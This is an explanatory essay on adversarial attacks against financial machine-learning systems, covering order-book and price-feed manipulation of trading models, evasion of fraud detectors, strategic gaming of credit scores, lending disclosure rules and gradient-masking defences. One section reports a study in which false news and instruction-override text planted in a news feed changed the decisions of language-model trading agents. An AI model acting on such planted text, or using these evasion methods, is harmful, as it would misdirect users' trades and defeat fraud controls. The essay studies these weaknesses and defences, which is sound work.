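Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested what an attacker could do with this. Their models reduce the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices at each moment to one number, the size-weighted average:

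SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where pᵢ is a price and sᵢ the number of shares that traders want or offer at that price. Suppose the book contains orders to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and to sell 1,000 at $9.02. The average is $9.01. If an attacker offers another 500 shares at $9.02, the average rises to $9.012, although nobody has traded. The new order is worth about $4,500, but it costs the attacker nothing if they cancel it before anyone accepts.

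Each input to the models contains 6,000 averages, taken from snapshots every hundredth of a second for one minute. The models predict whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The researchers used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, training on 16 days and testing on four.

The researchers trained a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain neural network), and an LSTM, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory of it. These models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Even profitable price models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points.

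In the white-box attack, the attacker places orders for whole numbers of shares at prices already in the order book, up to a total value of $100,000. A simulation carries each order forward through later snapshots until a trade occurs at the order's price. The capital in the table is the average value of the orders in successful attacks.

| Stock | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Capital |
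|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | MLP | 36.6% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric | MLP | 36.9% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.7% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

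Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points, so the damage came from where and when the attacker placed the orders. The attacker lost less than $1 on average, not counting transaction fees, because few of the orders were filled in so short a time.

The attack was less effective against Nvidia, mainly because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford. A budget of $100,000 covers about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 550 Nvidia shares. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, so each added share moved the average more. The attack calculates an ideal order size and rounds it to whole shares, which loses a lot of precision when each share has a large effect. This protects the model against attacks of this kind, but a method designed to search over whole shares might do better.

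### One pattern of orders for every minute

Goldblum and colleagues describe the white-box attack as entirely unrealistic. The attacker has to know the model and the right prediction, and chooses the first orders of the minute while already seeing how the minute ends. They therefore built a second attack without these advantages. It uses a universal perturbation, here a fixed sequence of orders that the attacker works out in advance on a surrogate model and historical data:

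minimise Σ L(f(SWA(xᵢ + δᵢ)), t) + γ Σ T(δᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the order book during one past minute, δᵢ is the effect of the attacker's orders on it, and t is the prediction the attacker wants. T measures the size of the orders relative to the book, and γ sets how strongly the attacker avoids large ones.

The table shows how often the sequence worked on new Ford data. It counts only inputs that the target model classified correctly without the sequence and that were not already in the class the attacker wanted.

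| Target | Sequence built on the linear model | Sequence built on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders made up only about 1% of the shares in the book. In one comparison, a sequence with no limit on size fooled the target on 157 of 341 inputs and took up 3.8% of the book. Penalising size cut the sequence to 0.9% of the book, and it still fooled the target on 123 inputs.

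The LSTM seemed robust to the direct attack on Ford but was the easiest model to fool by transfer. Judging by the drop in accuracy, the direct attack made about 80% of the MLP's correct predictions wrong, compared with 52% of the linear model's and 40% of the LSTM's. The direct attack fits its orders to each input and succeeds with any wrong answer, so it should do much better than a fixed sequence of orders. It did against the MLP and the linear model, but the two attacks did about equally well against the LSTM.

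Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, where the LSTM has harmful inputs nearby but its gradient doesn't lead the attacker to them. Under this hypothesis, the MLP's gradient does lead to them, and the two models share enough weaknesses for the attack to transfer. Order size may also matter, because the fixed sequence used larger orders than the successful direct attacks on the LSTM. If gradient masking is the cause, a firm that tested its LSTM only with direct gradient attacks would overestimate the model's safety.

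An attacker who wants the LSTM to predict a rise gains less control than readers might infer from the 40.5%, because the model is wrong on almost two-thirds of inputs without any attack and sometimes predicts a rise anyway.

To make a model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. This resembles spoofing, which traders have long done by hand. They place orders to fake supply or demand, intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States, which gives traders a reason not to try the attack but does not make the models harder to fool.

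The experiment does not demonstrate a working attack. The researchers chose simple models as a test bed and replayed historical data, in which no other trader reacts to the attacker's orders. They also measured the models' predictions rather than money made or lost. A trading firm's software decides separately whether to act on a prediction, and the attacker profits only if the firm's trades then move the price in the attacker's favor.

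### Tampering with the price feed

An attacker who can change the prices a trader receives doesn't need to place any orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) considers a dishonest broker, a hacked broker, and an intruder on the connection between a broker and one trader. The paper's three neural networks used 25 minutes of prices and volumes to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time.

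The researchers built one small pattern of price changes for each stock and model, using three days of data from January 2018, and tested it on the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or less than four cents on a $141 share. With the pattern added, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Half of the test samples were real rises, so the models probably predicted a rise about half the time without it. By another of the paper's measures, the pattern flipped 40% to 44% of predictions, pushing them toward a rise. Random noise of the same size flipped 16% to 18%, and those flips largely cancelled out.

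A different architecture gave almost no protection. For IBM and Apple stock, patterns built on one network made the others predict a rise 93% to 95% of the time. But the three networks shared the code that turns prices into 17 input features, and Nehemya and colleagues think this probably explains the result. Firms that calculate their features differently might share fewer weaknesses, although the experiment did not test this. Traders who start from the same popular open-source program would not have that protection.

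The most promising defence was to vary the data sources instead of the models. A trader can buy prices from several brokers and discard any that disagree. This would catch an attack through a single broker whatever model the trader uses. But extra feeds cost money, and unaltered feeds also disagree because of delays and errors. Retraining the model on altered prices worked poorly. It reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on genuine prices fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%.

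This attacker needs more access than Goldblum's. Someone who controls a broker's data feed has already broken into a trusted system, and may have simpler ways to make money from it. Nehemya and colleagues argue that attacks made by placing orders suit only stocks with little trading, because in a busy market the order book can change completely before the attacker's orders take effect. Goldblum and colleagues found a heavily traded stock easier to fool, but they simulated the attack on historical data, so they couldn't test whether real orders would arrive in time.

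### Agents that trade on news

Language models have given attackers another way to influence trades. Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect software agents that read the news and trade for them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied an attacker who can only post text in public and knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. They built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, gave it real market data for 15 US stocks and added false news to its feed.

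False news changed the trading agent's decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text meant to override its instructions. Two short false reports changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks. Random variation in the model does not explain this, since the decision never changed in 150 repeats without false news. Small differences in wording could matter more than the claim itself, which suggests that the agent responded to signs of credibility and could not check the facts.

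A false report of a scandal would worry a human trader too, whereas an adversarial image relies on a small change that exploits a pattern a person wouldn't use. The agent follows its instructions, but the evidence it uses is false. Keeping the model secret therefore helps little, because the attacker can guess how any trading model would respond to such news.

Using another vendor's model didn't solve the problem either. Wang and Saxena took the 12 false reports that worked best on the main agent and tried them on four models.

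| Model | Vendor | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 46% |

If the four models failed independently, a report would change all their decisions about 14% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a convincing report gives every model the same reason to trade. None of the reports changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions when the researchers marked them as adversarial, so a test that labels its attacks can make a model look much safer than it is.

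In a smaller test, GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of cases, about as often as the older GPT-4o. The most capable models of 2026 were not tested. They might judge plausibility better, but even a careful reader needs another source to confirm a report.

Models from different vendors may differ more in how they react to prices than in how they react to news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three language models the same 108 market situations and found that their decisions differed when price changes were the only information they had. Such differences could make agents less likely to all sell at once in a falling market.

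Several agents can also share one decision, and how they are connected seems to affect how easily false news changes it. In Wang and Saxena's tests on eight stocks, false news still changed 75% to 84% of decisions when agents debated with one another, depending on how the researchers defined the normal decision. It changed only 9% to 10% when one trader agent combined the reports of several analysts. The analysts all read the same feed, so combining their reports did not check the story against another source.

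An attacker does not make money just by changing a trading agent's decision. The attacker would also need money and a brokerage account to trade ahead of the victims. In a simulated two-month campaign, each false report drove an agent to trade about $16,000 of stock. A single report had little effect on the victim's returns. In the version that pushed agents to buy, the victims ended up $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because one of the six stocks rose.

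### What can a fraudster change?

A payment record mixes details that the fraudster chooses with details they can't touch. Someone using a stolen card can choose the merchant, the amount and the time. They can't change the age of the account or delete the cardholder's earlier purchases. For a linear score in which the fraudster can change each available feature by at most ε, the largest possible reduction is

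ε × the sum of the absolute weights on features the fraudster can change

If the features a fraudster can change carry 40% of the total weight, the fraudster has to change each one 2.5 times as much as if every feature were available. A bank can therefore make evasion harder by relying more on features that are difficult to manipulate, even if the fraudster knows the weights.

Many features also depend on one another. Suppose a fraud score rises with the amount of a payment and falls with the cardholder's total spending that day. An ordinary attack would lower the amount and raise the total. The fraudster can't do both with one payment, because lowering the amount also lowers the total. They could raise the total with other purchases first, but those cost money and the bank might block them.

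Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, propose keeping an altered record consistent by training a separate model to predict each dependent feature from the features that influence it, then using that model to update the dependent feature after every change. They also argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether anyone will notice it, because one implausible combination of values can make a record look wrong even if every value changed only slightly.

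The detector built by Itzhakev and colleagues compares each record with normal records of the class the model assigned to it. For fraud, this would mean comparing a payment the model has accepted with genuine payments only. A disguised fraud may look ordinary among all payments but odd among genuine ones. They tested their methods on data about social media users, hospital patients and video quality, so the results may not carry over to payments.

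### Adding purchases to a bank record

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) designs attacks around the limits a bank customer faces. It uses real records from three large financial institutions. Each record lists a client's transactions, with the type of merchant, the amount and the time. The most realistic attacks only add a few transactions to the end of a record, as a customer could do by making purchases.

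Two of the models predicted the client's age group, one predicted whether the client would leave the bank, and one predicted loan default. None of them detected fraud, but they are still relevant because banks use the same kind of network on the same kind of data to look for fraud.

The researchers trained the target on 65% of the data and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35%. They used the surrogate's gradients to choose which purchases to add. The table shows the share of predictions that changed. In the white-box and same-architecture tests, the target was a GRU, which, like an LSTM, reads a sequence in order. In the last column, the target was an LSTM and the surrogate was a convolutional network.

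| Prediction | Purchases added | White-box | Surrogate with the same architecture | Surrogate with a different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age group, second dataset | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Client leaving | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

The average fell from about 87% with white-box access to 61% with a surrogate of the same architecture and 46% with a different one. Secrecy therefore reduced the attacker's success, but much of it remained. Using a different architecture almost stopped the attack on the second age dataset but seemed to help it on the first. The target changed along with the surrogate, so some of the difference may come from the LSTM rather than the mismatch between architectures.

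Some of these changes might have happened with any added purchases, since the age models were only 55% to 67% accurate and their predictions may already have been close to changing. The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen purchases.

Adding a single purchase to records in the first age dataset changed 80% to 99% of predictions. Allowing larger amounts had no clear benefit, so the attacker didn't need to spend much. The models relied mostly on the type of merchant. These rates are close to the white-box results, so a fraudster without access to the model should expect to change fewer predictions.

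Adding purchases was also the easiest attack to detect. A separate network distinguished records with added purchases from genuine ones with 97% to 100% accuracy. The gradient-based attack kept using the same few merchant types, many of them unusual for the client. The hardest attack to detect replaced older transactions with plausible alternatives, and the detector's accuracy against it was between 42% and 66%. But a fraudster couldn't carry out this attack, because customers can't replace old transactions.

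I don't expect the detector to do as well in practice. The researchers trained and tested it on the same attacks, with equal numbers of altered and genuine records. Altered records would be much rarer in a bank's data, so even an accurate detector could raise more false alarms than correct ones. A fraudster who knew about the detector could also choose purchases that fool both networks.

### Disguising card fraud

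In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked models that detect card fraud. They used a public dataset of 284,807 payments by European cardholders over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Their logistic regression model caught 92% of the frauds in the test data, but only 56% after a single-step white-box attack.

They then tried the successful attacks on a random forest, which accepted 34 of the 36 altered frauds, or 94%. All 36 had already got past the logistic regression. The test data contained about 100 frauds, so around a third got past both models. The experiment is good evidence that two designs can share weaknesses. But both models were trained on the same dataset, so it is weak evidence of how well a fraudster would do if they had to find their own training data.

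The size of the change is a more serious problem. To protect the cardholders, the dataset replaces nearly all the original details with 28 anonymous numbers, each a mixture of several details. The attack changes each number by 2.2, which is often more than its original value. In the paper's example, one number goes from −0.002 to −2.2. A fraudster can't set these numbers directly and would have to find a real combination of merchant, time and other details that produces all 28 changes at once. Such a combination may not exist.

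The share of frauds caught stops falling at 56%, even when the attack makes larger changes. This is unexpected because logistic regression uses a weighted sum, so a larger step in the same direction should always lower the fraud score further and eventually disguise every fraud. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may no longer affect the classification, but this doesn't explain the plateau for a linear model. The 56% may therefore not be the lowest share an attacker could reach.

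### How realistic is the attacker?

Attackers face opposite problems in trading and fraud. Traders can buy much the same market data as their rivals, so an attacker can train a surrogate on nearly the same examples as the target. But the attacker rarely sees the target's predictions, only trades mixed with everyone else's, and may not know which firm made them. A fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment went through, but the bank's records are private.

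This difference should make secrecy more valuable for fraud models, because earlier experiments suggest that similar training data helps attacks transfer. The fraud studies don't measure how much more secrecy helps. Fursov and colleagues gave the attacker over a third of the bank's data, and Fok and colleagues gave the attacker all of the target's training data. Criminals can buy stolen card records, but these may come from other banks and rarely show which payments a fraud model flagged.

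The responses a fraudster gets are also noisy, because a bank may refuse a payment for other reasons, such as an empty account or a wrong expiry date. If a fraudster running a binary search mistakes such a refusal for a fraud alert, they will continue in the wrong half of the interval. They can repeat the test with another card, but that raises the cost, and the new card comes with a different cardholder's history.

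Fraudsters may still be able to afford these costs. Suppose a fraudster needs 100 test payments, about as many queries as it took to evade most of the malware detectors in Rashid and Such's study. If half are blocked and each blocked payment uses up a stolen card worth $20, the search costs $1,000. A fraud ring can spread that cost over many frauds only if the same trick works on many cards, so a bank benefits from using features that depend on the individual cardholder.

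Fraudsters also make small payments to check whether a stolen card works. A small payment reveals little about whether the bank would accept a large one, since the amount affects the score. It can still help the fraudster by creating a history with the merchant, as the small transfers did in the two-feature example.

An insider could remove much of this uncertainty without stealing the model, by leaking a list of the features and the blocking threshold. An outsider would then know which details to change and when to stop. Leaking the whole model would give the attacker white-box access, which raised the average success rate in Fursov and colleagues' tests from 61% to 87%.

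### Have attackers done this to real firms?

Attackers have manipulated the information that traders use. On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 index lost $136 billion within three minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* replays other false reports, including a fake press release about the company Emulex and a tweet about the drug maker Eli Lilly. Spoofing was also common enough for Congress to ban it.

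These cases show that false inputs can move markets, but not that anyone trained a surrogate model or calculated an adversarial example. The 2013 estimate also doesn't separate software's reactions from people's. One of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees had seen semi-automated fraud, but it probably didn't involve surrogates or adversarial examples either.

There is little public evidence of calculated attacks on deployed financial models. Nehemya and colleagues knew of no earlier attacks on high-frequency systems that rely on price and volume patterns. Like Goldblum, Fursov and Fok, they attacked models they had trained themselves. *TradeTrap* (2025), which tests complete trading agents, describes research on such weaknesses in finance as limited. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that private data and systems make results hard to reproduce,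 and that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

The lack of public cases doesn't settle whether such attacks happen. A fraud that evades a model because someone calculated how to disguise it looks much like any other missed fraud, and a price change of 0.02% looks like a data error. A bank that discovered such an attack would have good reasons to keep quiet, since publicity could embarrass it and help imitators. But criminals may have little need for these methods while stolen passwords and false news still work.

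A bank is better placed than outsiders to find out whether fraudsters are attacking its model. If they were searching for the score at which it blocks payments, confirmed frauds might cluster just below that score, or follow a run of small purchases with no obvious purpose except to lower the fraud score. Either pattern would give the bank a reason to test its model against a surrogate, though it wouldn't prove that someone had used one.

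## Does a secret credit model stop applicants from gaming it?

Ordinary loan applicants also try to get a better score from a bank. They open or close accounts, move money around or wait a few months before applying, because they have heard that it helps. Unlike the attackers described so far, they usually apply only once or twice, and many would repay the loan. The lender therefore wants to approve some applicants who try to influence its model.

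Computer scientists call this situation strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version, in which the lender first publishes its rule for approving loans. Applicants then change their features whenever approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The lender expects this, so it chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after applicants have responded.

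Suppose that a bank uses a single credit score, and that applicants who would score 60 or more without any gaming are good risks. Approval is worth $300 to each applicant, and raising the score costs $20 a point, so an applicant will pay for up to 300/20 = 15 points. If the bank announces a threshold of 60, everyone who starts at 45 or above gets a loan, including the bad risks between 45 and 60. The bank should therefore ask for 15 points more than it really wants:

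announced threshold = 60 + 300/20 = 75

For an applicant who starts at 60, reaching 75 is just worth the money. One who starts at 59 would have to spend $320 to gain $300, so they don't try. As a result, the bank now approves exactly the people it wants.

This accuracy costs good applicants money. Someone who starts at 65 has to spend $200 to get a loan they already deserved. The bank also starts making mistakes again if gaming the score costs some people less than others. For example, a bad risk who starts at 45 can reach 75 if each point costs them $10, while a good risk who starts at 64 can't if each point costs them $30.

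### Gaming and real improvement

The example treats every added point as fake, but some changes make an applicant more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives holding multiple credit cards as an example of gaming, because it has nothing to do with repayment. Paying off a debt does make repayment more likely, because it leaves the applicant with more money each month for the new loan. Someone who rises from 50 to 60 that way has become a good risk. Clearing a credit card could be either gaming or a real improvement, because the applicant might clear it for good or clear it just before the lender checks and then borrow again.

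Secrecy discourages improvement as well as gaming, because applicants can't tell which changes would help. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if any reasonable rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it, a simple linear one can too. A lender that wants to encourage improvement may therefore be able to use a weighted sum, which is also easy to explain.

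### Guessing a hidden rule

Applicants can learn something about a secret rule from what happens to other people. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA campaign collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the company SCHUFA's secret credit score. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report that a quick search found the phrase "hack your credit score" on more than 50,000 websites and in 3,000 YouTube videos.

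Ghalme and colleagues model this as a second learning problem. Each applicant sees the features and results of some other applicants, works out an approximate rule from them, and responds to that rule. The lender uses a rule designed for applicants who know it exactly, and hopes that secrecy will add some protection. In the example, the bank keeps its threshold of 75 but doesn't announce it.

| Threshold that applicants believe in | Starting scores that get a loan | Good risks refused |
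|---|---|---|
| 75 (correct) | 60 and above | None |
| 80 | 65 and above | Those from 60 to 65 |
| 70 | 75 and above | Those from 60 to 75 |

When the cutoff is 75, guessing 70 does three times as much damage as guessing 80. Applicants who guess 80 either raise their scores more than they need to or give up, and only those who give up lose the loan. Applicants who guess 70 raise their scores only to 70, and the bank refuses them all. It also refuses those who start between 70 and 75, who do nothing because they think they already qualify.

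Ghalme and colleagues measure the effect on the lender as

price of opacity = error rate when applicants guess the rule − error rate when they know it

A positive price means that secrecy makes the lender less accurate. In their model, hiding a given rule can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether the additional refusals go to good or bad risks. In the example, with a threshold of 75, they all go to good risks. Secrecy would have helped if the bank had left its threshold at 60. Applicants who wrongly believed the threshold was 65 would then need a starting score of 50 to get through, compared with 45 if they knew the rule. Secrecy can therefore help a lender that has ignored gaming and harm one that has already allowed for it.

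The paper proves that secrecy raises the error rate whenever it changes the result for more than twice as many applicants as the disclosed rule misjudges. Suppose the disclosed rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 20%. Even if secrecy corrects every existing mistake, it misjudges the other 15%, so the error rate rises by at least 10 percentage points.

The researchers then simulated applicants using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. These applicants could change six features, including their available credit and how much of their card limit they used. When each had seen only a few other people's results, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096 results, far more than an ordinary applicant is likely to see.

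Applicants with few useful contacts did worst. In one simulation, people learned about the lender's rule from their friends on Prosper and from friends of friends. One woman would have got a loan with her original details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She misjudged the rule so badly that the lender refused her after she changed her details.

These results depend on how applicants handle uncertainty. The main simulations assume that applicants treat their best guess as correct. Real applicants might aim higher to be safe, which would do less harm, as the table shows. The researchers also used Prosper's own risk grades as the right answers, not whether borrowers repaid. The price of opacity compares keeping a rule secret with disclosing the same rule, so it can't show whether a lender would do better with a different, secret rule.

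### Paying people to fool a phone app

Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment to test how real people respond, with 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya use apps that score applicants by how they use their phones, and about 27% of adults had such a loan at the time. The researchers built a similar app. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner.

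The researchers first recorded normal phone use, then measured how hard each behaviour was to change. They randomly offered people small rewards for single behaviours, such as three shillings for each text sent. Their model assumes that changing a behaviour by d units costs the person cd²/2, so that each further unit is harder than the last. If the reward is β per unit, the person chooses d to maximise

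βd − cd²/2

which gives d = β/c. The researchers know β and can measure d, so they can calculate c. In the latest estimates, from the appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), c is 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with rewards in US cents. A reward of one cent per text therefore produces about 29 extra texts a week, while one cent per call produces only about two extra calls.

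People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. In the 2020 version, someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences damage the predictions, because if everyone could game a rule equally well, all scores would shift by the same amount and the lender could subtract it.

The researchers used the estimated costs to build a rule that accounts for gaming. The standard rule for predicting income rewarded outgoing calls and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The adjusted rule cut that deduction to 0.107 cents, because people can easily send fewer texts. In their model, someone can raise their score through one behaviour by β²/c, where β is the rule's weight on that behaviour and c measures the cost of changing it. Cutting the weight on texts by 73% therefore cuts the possible gain by 93%.

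In the final stage, some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the whole formula, such as five shillings for every ten calls and minus one shilling for every ten texts, and could use sliders to work out their payment. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
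|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%. The paper emphasises that the disclosed adjusted rule's error was only 8% higher than the hidden standard rule's. But a lender could also hide the adjusted rule, and disclosing it increased its error by 13%. In the 2025 version of the study, the estimated increase from disclosing the adjusted rule is 9.3%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 18%.

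Secrecy therefore helped both rules in Kenya but harmed the rule that accounted for gaming in the Prosper simulations. This is probably partly because the Kenyan payments rose and fell gradually with the score, so a participant who stopped slightly short lost only a little, whereas a loan applicant who stops slightly short gets nothing. Also, the Kenyan rule that accounted for gaming relied less on behaviours that are easy to change, while the Prosper one demanded extra points from everyone.

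Participants who had to guess the income rule may have tried to game it and failed. On average they made about seven fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. But behaviour varied so much that none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

The experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Participants had little chance to learn a hidden rule, because each challenge lasted a week and nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing the disclosed version for the same target. A real credit score can stay in use long enough for people to compare results. However, the experiment disclosed its rules far more fully than a lender is likely to. The rules were also weak predictors. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and none of the rules predicted whether a borrower would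 repay.

Firms often combine secrecy with regular retraining, so that the model catches up with whatever applicants have learned. In a simulation from the 2020 paper, retraining took about 1,000 rounds to bring the standard rule's average squared error close to 1.9, which the adjusted rule achieved immediately. The standard rule's error was 3,961 once people had responded to it, 626 after one round of retraining and 8.4 after two. When each round used only the latest data, the rule kept swinging between two extremes. The researchers chose this example to show how retraining can fail, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

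### What lenders have to disclose

A US lender can't keep all of its reasoning secret. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons. In 2024 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explained that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It described refusal notices as a way for applicants to correct mistakes and improve their credit, so the law deliberately helps applicants respond to the model.

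Lenders that use a complicated model must still give applicants specific reasons for a credit denial. The CFPB said so in a 2022 circular, which Shah describes in *CFPB Affirms Compliance with ECOA Adverse Action Notice Requirements*, and repeated it in 2023. Some lawyers objected. *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) accused the bureau of "overt suspicion towards AI and machine learning".

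The bureau has since changed its position on other parts of the law. In May 2025 it withdrew several guidance documents, many of them about the Act or Regulation B, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending*. In 2026 it amended the regulation, but its summary of the changes, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not reasons for refusal. In May 2026 it issued a circular confirming that lenders who use machine learning must still give specific and accurate reasons, as National Mortgage Professional reported in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

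In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them. This is broader than a list of reasons for one refusal, but it doesn't clearly require a lender to publish its model's weights. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which will bring further duties, but the EU has postponed them.

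### What a refusal letter gives away

An applicant can learn much more from a list of reasons than from the refusal itself. Suppose a lender adds up 30 weighted features, and its letter ranks the four that lowered the applicant's score most. From the refusal alone, the applicant learns one comparison, that their total was below the threshold. The ranking adds 29 more. Each of the first three reasons lowered the score more than the next one on the list, and the fourth lowered it more than each of the other 26 features.

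Someone who collected thousands of such letters, along with the applicants' details, could narrow down the weights much faster than from decisions alone, though they would learn less per application than from exact scores. Each letter also requires a real application in somebody's name. A lender can reveal less by leaving its reasons unranked or grouping several features under one heading, but the reasons still have to be specific.

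A single applicant learns what to change but not by how much. If the letter gives "too many recent credit applications" as the reason, the applicant knows to make fewer, but not how long to wait or whether waiting will be enough. They may stop short of the threshold, like the applicants in the example who believed it was 70. Telling people how far they fell short would help those who only want to look better as well as those who are willing to improve.

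Lenders have good reasons to keep the exact weights and threshold confidential. If refusal letters disclosed them, fraudsters who applied for loans would see them too. In Kenya, disclosure made both kinds of rule less accurate, and a lender that misjudges more borrowers may have to charge everyone more. Disclosure is also hard to undo, because a few people who have seen a rule can spread it to the whole market.

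Replacing secrecy with a rule that accounts for gaming also takes work. Björkegren and colleagues concede that experiments like theirs are probably not feasible in many settings. They also tried a cheaper method, a survey asking people how they would respond to rewards. For the income rule, their model predicts an error under disclosure of $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for one based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment, so the survey would provide about 80% of the experiment's benefit. For the intelligence rule, the three predicted errors were almost the same. They did not test the survey-based rules on participants.

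The case for confidentiality is weaker for the reasons a lender gives when it refuses credit. Even if a lender worries that naming a feature will teach applicants to fake it, Regulation B does not allow the lender to substitute a more convenient reason. The lender can avoid naming the feature only by giving it less weight, so that it is no longer one of the main reasons for refusing anyone.

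## Which defences hold when the attacker knows the model?

A lender that has to explain its refusals can't keep its whole model secret, and a leak can expose any firm's model. Firms therefore need some defences that work even when the attacker knows the model. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the model and counting how many of its answers stay correct. That count overstates the defence's strength if the attack misses inputs that would fool the model.

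### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Most white-box attacks follow the model's gradient. In gradient masking, the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction even though harmful inputs lie close by. Suppose the bank in the two-feature example rounds both features to one decimal place before scoring a payment. The fraudulent payment with x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1.1 still scores 0.3, and changing either feature by 0.01 leaves the score the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it leaves the payment unchanged. But a fraudster who knows about the rounding can choose a direction as if the features were not rounded. Lowering the amount to 1.0 and raising the payment history to 1.3 brings the score to −0.3, and the payment goes through.

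In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it mathematically. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping changes to the input within the limits each designer had set.

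The seven defences hid the gradient in different ways, and the attackers used a different method against each. Some defences cleaned the image with a step that, like rounding, has no useful gradient. The attackers ran the real cleaning step but calculated the gradient as if it left the image unchanged, which works because cleaning is supposed to change the image very little. Other defences made random choices, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws, as Uesato and colleagues did against random resizing. Others passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew far too large, and the attackers rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

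Six of the seven defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used alone. The seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and the better-known one kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

The attackers in these tests knew the architecture, the weights and the defence. They also knew how the model made its random choices, but not which ones it would make on a particular input.

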